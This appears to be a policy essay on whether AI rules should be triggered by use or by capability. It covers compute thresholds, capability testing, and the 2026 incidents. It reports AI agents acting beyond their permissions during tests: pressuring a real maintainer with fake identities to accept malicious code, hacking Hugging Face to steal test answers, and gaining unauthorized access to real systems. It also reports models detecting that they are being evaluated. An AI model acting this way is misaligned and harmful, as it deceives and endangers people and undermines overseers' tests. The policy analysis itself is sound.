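If every possible use counts, an assistant's intended purpose is whatever it can do, and the use-based rule becomes a capability rule. It would be a poor one because, unlike a capability tier, it would not exempt weak models. An assistant would be high-risk if it could even attempt a high-risk task. A small, inaccurate chatbot can rank job applicants, so it would be classed with the most advanced models. Each developer would also have to show suitable accuracy in hiring, lending, education and many other fields, and testers would no longer have a defined task to concentrate on.

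If only declared uses count, a developer can escape the rule by disclaiming hiring in its terms of service, then keep selling subscriptions to recruiters who ignore the disclaimer. Similarly, the blood pressure app opened with a disclaimer that had little to do with what the company offered on the next screen.

The best defense of the Commission's middle course is that a developer that excludes a use must also stop seeking customers for it. If it wants recruiters' business, it has to accept the duties for hiring tools. Regulators can check its choice by reading advertisements and contracts, without measuring how capable the model is. Article 25 deals with a customer who overrides the exclusion. Capability still matters because it helps show which uses a developer should have foreseen, but it isn't enough on its own to make an assistant high-risk.

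Under EU law, the regulation of some products already depends on more than their stated purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI meant to make a household gas appliance more efficient, which counts as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide. This test uses severity of harm rather than the maker's intention. It would be difficult to apply to a general assistant, because the consequences of a wrong answer depend on what someone uses it for. A mistaken summary could be a nuisance if the text is a novel but fatal if it is a list of a patient's allergies.

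The draft's main weakness is that its test for exclusions relies mostly on what the provider writes. A developer could remove every reference to hiring while its assistant still ranked applicants for anyone who asked. Regulators should also ask for evidence that the exclusion affects the product. Testers could give the assistant a few hundred ordinary requests from an excluded field and count how many it carries out, much as Weissman and colleagues did. Some failures are inevitable, but an assistant that carries out nearly all the requests has no meaningful exclusion.

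In medicine, such a test should not reward every refusal. Some of the forbidden advice in the 2024 experiment was what a bystander needs to hear, such as to call an ambulance or give naloxone for an opioid overdose. Weissman and colleagues suggest separate criteria for bystanders, and perhaps a new kind of authorization for "generalized" decision support, though they say the best way to assess such a broad product is unknown. A developer that excludes medical use should still let its assistant give basic emergency advice, but under the FDA guidance used in the experiment, software was most likely to count as a device in emergencies.

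## How capability tiers are measured, missed and gamed

Assigning an assistant to a capability tier doesn't require knowing what it is for, but someone has to find out what it can do. Device makers can reduce the evidence they must provide by choosing a convenient predicate or describing a modest use. AI developers have similar choices in how they train a model and how hard they test it, and under the American state laws they also decide what level of capability counts as dangerous.

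### Estimating the computation

The frontier laws start with training computation, which anyone can estimate if the developer publishes two figures:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model does two operations, a multiplication and an addition, to process the token, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

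Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, so it uses 32 billion parameters per token. Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, according to later versions of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

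That is less than a third of the EU's threshold. K2.5 has the same basic design as Moonshot's 2025 model, K2. If Moonshot started from K2's weights, K2's training counts too, because the EU threshold applies to cumulative compute. Even if that training used as much compute as K2.5's, the total would be only about 6 × 10^24.

The same calculation works for the fully open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), which are unrelated to Kimi, and for the South Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

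| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon, 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon, 36B-A4B | About 4 billion | 22 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| A.X K2 | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

All four are below the EU threshold. For comparison, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Both are above the EU threshold but below the American one. If those estimates are right, the state laws would not cover a company whose largest model was GPT-5.

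Outsiders have to rely on estimates like these because companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact computation they used, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. The formula also omits some computation, such as that used to generate the about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in K2-Horizon's training data. A regulator would need the developer's own records.

### Capable models below the threshold

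Two of the K2-Horizon models allow an unusually clean comparison because the developers trained both on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. The first uses all of its 32 billion parameters for every token, while the second uses only about 4 billion and took roughly an eighth of the computation to train. The second matched the first or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, but only the first would have exceeded a training compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

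Better training data can have a similar effect. A.X K2 was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet it scored over 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks. Its developers attribute much of the gain to more careful data selection, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

With distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, which gives some of the benefit of the large training run without repeating it. If the smaller model has 8 billion parameters and trains on a trillion tokens, the formula gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, however capable the model it imitates. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further, takes even less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the typical amount at under 1% of the original computation.

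A user can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold laws and finds that none counts computation at run time. It suggests that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

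The extra computation can be small compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. If someone asked a model the size of Kimi K2.5 to attempt one problem 1,000 times, writing 10,000 tokens each time:

run-time computation ≈ 2 × (32 × 10^9) × 1,000 × 10,000 ≈ 6.4 × 10^17 FLOP

That is less than a millionth of the computation used to train it. Repeated attempts help most when the user can quickly tell which one worked. An attacker can run hacking code and see whether it breaks into a test machine, but checking a pathogen design takes laboratory work. So training computation is probably a worse proxy for hacking ability than for biological danger.

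*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* recommends including run-time computation in any measure of performance. This would be hard to do in advance because developers do not know how long customers will let a model run. A law could instead require developers to test each model with ample run-time computation, which would measure its effect on performance directly.

### How quickly a threshold ages

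According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold is effective only if advanced models need large computing clusters that governments can monitor and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers might eventually avoid monitoring, according to the paper, by spreading a training run over many small clusters. Progress in efficiency could also make models below the threshold dangerous.

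Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of running AI to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question.

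At that rate, a set of attempts that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two years. The cost would probably fall more slowly than that, because Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a particular score drops most steeply at first. After two years, that cost was falling by a factor of about five a year.

Other measures show much smaller declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that AI companies' posted prices, adjusted for quality, roughly halved each year. The cost per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models write many more tokens while they reason. Zhu's figure is more relevant to a business planning its budget, but the cost of reaching a fixed score is a better guide for a regulator who wants to know when criminals will be able to afford an old capability.

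Neither study measured training computation. They show how soon people can afford to use a capability, and a FLOP threshold doesn't adjust for that.

How soon people can download a capable model also matters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The delay was already short in 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind.

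These figures measure general ability, and developers may have had stronger unreleased models. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

When a law or company policy restricts access to a closed model because of what it can do, anyone may be able to download a similar model in less than a year. The delay still helps if defenders use the time to repair their software.

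Over time, fixed thresholds also cover more models than lawmakers intended. No model on the market had passed 10^26 FLOP when President Biden's order introduced that figure in 2023. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Grok 3 became the first to do so in February 2025, and that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The same threshold can therefore cover large models that have become ordinary and miss small ones that have learned from the most capable models.

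### What a test can rule out

Regulators could avoid the proxy by testing what each model can do. Developers run most of these tests themselves, and outside testers often depend on their permission. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Anthropic did not give the AI Security Institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The EU's AI Office has had the power to run its own evaluations since August 2026.

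Outside testing is difficult even with full access. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after AI agents acted against real people during one of them, and by October 1 it was ready to resume most of its work. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The institute had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the tighter limits may make some tests less realistic.

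A test for a dangerous capability is easier to interpret when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can do so. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. In its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task if it had been willing. Martino Lena considers this defensible but points out that it is a choice about which kind of mistake to prefer. Another developer could make the same model look much safer by counting refusals as failures.

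The number of attempts matters too. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent:

chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.99^(number of attempts)

A tester who makes 20 attempts has only an 18% chance of seeing the model succeed, so they could honestly report that it failed every time. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99% chance of seeing it succeed. Stroke software is easier to test because its developer knows roughly how many scans a hospital will run through it, and the hospital has no reason to keep trying until the software makes a mistake.

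The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models also increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Good behavior in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

Results for one model may reveal little about the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger. This is a good reason to set thresholds with a margin of safety, as Raman and colleagues advise.

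They also recommend comparing each model with an appropriate base case, and the choice of base case can decide the result. Suppose every new model makes an attacker's task 10% easier than the previous one. A company that compares each model only with the last one would never find a substantial increase, but after ten models the attacker would be about 2.6 times better off. A fixed starting point would prevent this problem, which is much like predicate creep. Google's comparison with a world without generative AI is better in this respect than a comparison with whatever is already on sale.

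### Companies that revise their own tiers

When a result falls near a threshold, the company that wrote the threshold usually decides what the result means. Anthropic, for example, had already redefined its tier for AI research in version 3.1 of its policy, and the August *Risk Report* lists further updates to that threshold and to the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

On November 10, 2026, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the AI research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. According to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the company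 was uncertain.

Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Acting on a forecast is also cautious, since it allows safeguards to start early. But outsiders cannot check a company's expectations about models it has not built the way they can check a test result by repeating the test. If companies can rely on their own forecasts, a less careful one could forecast that it was still safely below the threshold.

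In August, Anthropic also raised its risk rating for a group of smaller hazards, including models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions, from "very low" to "low", according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). It cited recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. These incidents happened outside the planned tests and showed that the earlier rating was probably too low.

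OpenAI's latest revision had a similar cause. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra. OpenAI was rewriting the document that defined its tiers while deciding whether Astra belonged in the top one.

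It is somewhat unclear who grades models at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that in July the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, whereas they can look up which part of the FDA reviews a medical device.

Companies also judge for themselves whether they have kept their broader safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal on October 6, almost three months early, and removed it from its current goals on October 19. Anthropic designed the comparison, ran it and judged the result, but it keeps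 an archive of former goals with their original wording, so anyone can at least check whether it changed the target.

None of these cases is clear evidence of gaming. Anthropic raised a risk rating and announced that it had met a threshold when it could have kept quiet, and OpenAI tightened its safeguards at considerable cost. But the companies made all these changes on their own authority. The laws that require published frameworks make such changes visible but don't prevent them.

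### A protein model outside the EU's category

Some models could be dangerous in one field while having little general ability. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Scientists can use it to develop vaccines and other treatments. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through a service that filters requests.

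Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation and did not test them. They also mention other work concluding that today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk.

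The EU's systemic-risk duties do not seem to apply, even if the danger is real. The AI Act imposes them only on general-purpose models, and the Commission's guidelines set their own tests for which models count as general-purpose.

| Test | What it requires | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, by computation | More than 10^23 FLOP | Met by the largest version |
| General-purpose, by output | Generates language, or turns text into images or video | Not met, because it generates proteins |
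| Presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP | Not met |
| Designation by the Commission | A general-purpose model with capabilities or impact equal to the most advanced | Blocked unless ESM3 counts as general-purpose |

Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP as the training computation of the smallest version, but this is almost certainly a mistake. They report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion training tokens, so the formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21. Reaching their figure would have required about 165 passes through the training data. The figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version much better. If it is wrong, the smallest version, which anyone can download, falls below even the EU's lowest computation test, and the gap is wider than the paper suggests.

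The AI Act itself leaves more room than the guidelines do to cover biological models such as ESM3. It never defines "significant generality", and ESM3 performs several different tasks within biology. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. It would be odd for lawmakers to include them if no biological model could qualify.

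Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 under its existing powers, and that it revise the guidelines so that a model can be general within a specialized field. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could change them without new legislation. Parliament and the Council could also amend the Act to allow designation of any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria. This would be more reliable but take longer.

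The amendment seems better in principle, because a protein model's danger doesn't depend on whether it can also do unrelated tasks. Lowering the computation threshold for biology would help less. Biden's revoked order had a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered the largest ESM3 model but not the one people can download. An intended-use rule would do no better, since ESM3's stated use is ordinary scientific research.

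### Making tiers harder to game

Defenders of computation thresholds generally accept that computation is a crude measure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" and proposes that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold. Capability tests would help the panel set it. The paper argues against making tests the main trigger, because nobody can write a test for a risk they have not thought of.

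A threshold works fairly well as a first filter when crossing it only requires the developer to test the model and report the results. The developer of a large but harmless model then spends some time and money on this. The filter misses dangerous models below the threshold, so a law also needs a way to add individual models. The EU's power of designation is useful for this, provided that the Commission hears about the model in time and the definitions do not prevent designation, as they do with ESM3.

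Someone also has to keep the definition current. The European Commission can change the AI Act's thresholds without a new law, and the Act lists improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. The agency would consult the industry, which has most of the expertise and an interest in a narrow definition. Publishing the reasons for each change would make it easier to notice if the companies had too much influence.

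Outside audits would address the problem of companies grading themselves. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its network of evaluators so that the government can check what developers claim. An auditor who only reads a company's report will not discover that the testers gave up after 20 attempts. The auditor needs to see the original records and repeat some of the tests with different instructions and a larger budget.

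Martino Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office publish a standard list of the judgment calls developers make, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Developers would have to state what they chose in each case and why. The AI Office could then compare companies and question those whose choices were consistently more lenient. The proposal is modest because it doesn't dictate the choices, but it would give auditors a place to start. Regulators could ask device makers to explain their choice of predicate in the same way.

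## Which rule catches dangerous general-purpose systems

Better tests and outside audits help only if the law covers a dangerous system early enough for someone to act on the results. Several incidents and government decisions in 2026 show what each kind of rule would have covered.

Suppose the use rule covers a list of high-stakes uses, such as hiring and diagnosis, and requires the provider to show before sale that its product is fit for the stated use. The capability rule covers the most advanced models and requires their developers to test for dangerous skills, secure the models and report serious incidents. A combined rule applies the two separately, as the EU's AI Act does, so a system can fall under either or both.

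### A hacking test that reached real people

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive cybersecurity, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 and six other models a hacking exercise on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says the testers had switched off the developers' filters against misuse and allowed internet access to see the models' full abilities.

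In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only an alert person had prevented it. The behavior began on July 25. AISI noticed it on July 28 and stopped the tests within about an hour.

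The use rule would probably not have covered Mythos 5, since finding software flaws for defenders doesn't obviously fit any of the EU's listed uses. Even if the rule had applied, a reviewer would mainly have checked how well the model found flaws, so a model that deceives strangers to finish its task could easily pass.

The capability rule would have covered Mythos 5 before its release in June. Anthropic describes the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company would have had to run safety tests beforehand and report the incident afterwards. But AISI made the mistakes that mattered most. It did not monitor the exercise live, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the task was impossible within the permitted limits. A rule that applies only to developers would not have covered AISI.

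A capability rule also calls for more tests of this kind, so it creates some of the risk it is meant to control. The rule should therefore require anyone who runs a highly capable model without its safeguards, including a government agency, to contain and monitor the model. That duty would have applied to AISI from the first run.

### Astra and the hardest network

AISI's next major result is more favorable to capability tiers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both OpenAI models broke into the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

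Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computation. The safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

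OpenAI had already rated Sol High and Astra Critical for cybersecurity when AISI published this result on December 1. The outside test found a large difference between the two. This is only one comparison, in a simulation, but it suggests that a company's tiers can reflect a real difference in ability.

SecurityWeek reports that the Critical rating also required additional safeguards before release, and that in OpenAI's tests Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. Attackers can keep trying, so OpenAI would also need to block their accounts.

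The use rule would have done little about Astra's hacking ability. Even if Astra counted as high-risk in the EU because OpenAI had not ruled out its use in hiring, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra was suitable for hiring, which is unrelated to breaking into networks. The capability rule would have made OpenAI responsible for the relevant tests and safeguards before release, and a statute could have made OpenAI's voluntary commitments binding.

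### The June export-control order

In June 2026, the US government acted on a model's capability without a published threshold. An executive order on June 2 had created a voluntary process in which developers could give the government up to 30 days to assess "covered frontier models". The government would use classified benchmarking to decide which models qualified, according to the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

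On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of defenders. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

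Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The Amazon report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which every model Anthropic tested could reproduce. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

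The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. According to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official believed the company's response to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough for the government to check.

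If Anthropic is right, the order did little for security and caused considerable harm. Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and some defenders lost their best tool for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the same standard would halt essentially all new releases by frontier developers. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere.

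A published capability rule would probably have handled this better. Anthropic would have had to give the government a review before June 9, and both would have known how serious a bypass had to be to delay the release. When deciding whether to withdraw one model, the government should also consider what attackers could do with the models still available. That comparison is the right one for an emergency order, though it is a poor way to set long-term tiers.

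The use rule would not have applied to the reported bypass. But intended use did affect who regained access first. The government let some US organizations resume using Mythos 5 on June 26, before the general public regained Fable 5. A combined rule could make this distinction from the start, restricting a dangerous model while letting vetted defenders keep using it.

The order also affected other companies. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that the government reportedly approved a broad launch in July. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that the voluntary framework was still unpublished in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Companies that have not seen the threshold cannot plan for it,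 and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models. Some of the strongest open models come from Chinese developers, who were unlikely to join a voluntary American program. This is a large gap for a rule about dangerous capabilities.

### Sexual deepfakes

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of minors. The harm was severe, but it did not depend on Grok being among the world's most capable models, because a much smaller image generator can produce such pictures.

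A capability rule might have covered Grok's developer, since training Grok 3 took more than 10^26 FLOP, but it would have helped very little. Frontier laws mostly concern risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a developer could meet all its duties under them and still offer a tool for making sexual deepfakes.

The EU's list of high-risk uses has no entry for such images, so regulators turned to other laws. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* describes an investigation by French prosecutors and action by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, under the Online Safety Act. Both could move quickly because people already agreed that the images were harmful.

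The EU later added a ban on AI "nudification" apps, announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The ban applies from December 2 and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A use-based rule can therefore cover the problem, but lawmakers first had to add the use to the law, which took most of a year.

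Just Security argues that Grok shows why capability and use are hard to separate. If a simple request produces an unlawful image, removing the image and punishing the user doesn't stop the tool from making another. Blocking such requests only in certain countries doesn't keep the images out, because someone can make them elsewhere and send them across the border. Just Security wants providers to stop the system from generating the images at all.

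That is a good argument about the remedy, but severity of harm is a better trigger than a capability tier, because the duty should apply equally to a weak image generator and a strong one. The provider should have to put effective safeguards in place before launch, even if it offers the product for general use and its terms forbid sexual deepfakes. Otherwise it could rely on a disclaimer, as some providers of health chatbots do.

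### Hiring and credit

Even a simple system for screening job applicants or borrowers can affect many people. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against older people, among others. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the United States, without deciding whether the software discriminated.

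Even a small error rate matters at a large scale. If a tool screens a million job applications and wrongly rejects 2% of them, it makes 20,000 mistakes. The employers may never notice, because they don't interview the people the tool rejected. A bank's credit model can cause similar harm by denying loans to people who would have repaid them.

The use rule covers both kinds of system before sale, while the capability rule would never cover a simple screening tool, however many people it harmed. The EU's duties for these systems start in December 2027, so until then people must rely mainly on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

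A hiring agent built on an advanced model could fall under both rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the EU's AI Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent intended for hiring would be high-risk, and the developer of its underlying model could have separate duties.

Those duties don't make the hiring agent fair. The developer might test whether the model helps with weapons but never check whether it rejects qualified applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's requirements for accuracy, consistency and robustness suit agents that act over many steps. The use rule covers the right product here, but regulators still need a good way to test it.

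### Does the EU's law cover tests?

Agents from both companies also attacked outsiders during tests in 2026. The Next Web reports that two OpenAI models, including Sol, hacked into Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after an outside company's test environment mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic later reviewed four incidents, all in tests by the same outside company, which had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

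*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the two companies involved had volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the Commission asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of.

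On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the decision could be delayed until January. The Commission said it was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it has not found that either company broke the law. Fines could reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

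The legal difficulty is that the AI Act exempts much research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes two exemptions:

- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The paper reads this narrowly, so it would not protect a model the company also wants to sell.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. This is the more serious obstacle for the Commission.

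Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays both sides of the dispute from Euronews. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks that the Act clearly doesn't apply to testing and that an agent's escape during development doesn't put the agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but thinks the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

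Scannell's reading seems closer to the text, which exempts testing done before a model is on the market and sets no condition about whom the test harms. But it may not settle the case for every model. OpenAI had begun a limited preview of Sol on June 26, and the exemption would no longer cover Sol if it was already on the EU market when it attacked Hugging Face.

Under the Act, developers may also have to notify the Commission of a highly capable model while they are still training it, so lawmakers evidently wanted some oversight before sale. But this duty is much weaker than a power to regulate a laboratory's experiments.

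Even if the Commission's interpretation wins, the law would start to apply only after the model had escaped and affected someone in the EU. The AI Office could then penalize poor containment, but it could not use that interpretation to inspect a dangerous test beforehand.

The use rule does no better with a model that nobody sells yet. Ordinary law may help after an attack. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The threat of damages could encourage companies to contain their models better, but it depends on someone discovering the attack and tracing it to the company responsible.

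The EU could instead amend the exemption so that developers of systemic-risk models must contain them and report escapes from the start of training. Research on less capable models would stay exempt.

### The cases compared

| Case | Use rule | Capability rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Probably not covered | Covered before release | Anthropic owes tests, security and incident reports; AISI owes containment only if the law also covers testers |
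| Astra and Zero Energy | Hacking ability not covered | Covered before release | OpenAI owes tests and stronger safeguards before release |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Reported bypass not covered | Covered before release; the government acted three days after | Anthropic owes a review before release, and vetted defenders could keep access |
| Sexual deepfakes made with Grok | Covered once lawmakers add the use; in the EU, from December 2026 | Developer may be covered, but its duties don't address this harm | Provider owes safeguards from the date of the ban |
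| Hiring and credit systems | Covered before sale; in the EU, from December 2027 | Simple systems not covered | Provider owes tests and documents; employer or bank owes oversight |
| Agents that attacked outsiders during companies' tests | Not covered | Models covered, but the EU's power over testing is disputed | OpenAI and Anthropic owe containment and reports, if the duties start before sale |

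The combined rule covers all six cases, at least in principle, while neither rule does so alone. However, the cases are not a random sample of dangerous systems, because they are well known and most of them led someone to propose or apply a rule. A specialized model such as ESM3, the protein model outside the EU's systemic-risk category, could still fall outside both rules.

### A worked comparison

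The value of each rule depends on how many harmful systems it catches and how much harm those systems would have done. Suppose a country has 100 AI systems in high-stakes uses, 20 of them harmful, and eight highly capable general-purpose systems, four of them dangerous. No system is in both groups, and reviewing a harmful system always identifies it as harmful and prevents the harm.

Count the harm from each of the 20 harmful uses as 1, and the harm from each dangerous capable system as h.

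| Rule | Systems reviewed | Harmful systems caught | Needless reviews | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 100 | 20 of 24 | 80 | 20 |
| Capability | 8 | 4 of 24 | 4 | 4h |
| Combined | 108 | 24 of 24 | 84 | 20 + 4h |

The capability rule prevents more harm than the use rule if:

4h > 20, so h > 5

If a dangerous capable system does twice as much harm as a harmful use, the capability rule prevents 8 units of harm and the use rule prevents 20. If it does 10 times as much, the capability rule prevents 40 and the use rule still prevents 20. The use rule catches five times as many harmful systems in both cases, so the number of systems caught doesn't show which rule prevents more harm.

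The value of h depends largely on how likely a disaster is. If a dangerous capable system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 20,000 times as much harm as a harmful use, h is 20, but if the chance is 1 in 10,000, h is only 2. The incidents of 2026 show that models can attack real targets, though AISI found no resulting harm in its case. None of the incidents shows how likely a much larger disaster is.

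Needless reviews also have a cost. Let c be the cost of reviewing a harmless system under the use rule, and k the cost under the capability rule, both in the same units as the harm:

net benefit of the use rule = 20 − 80c

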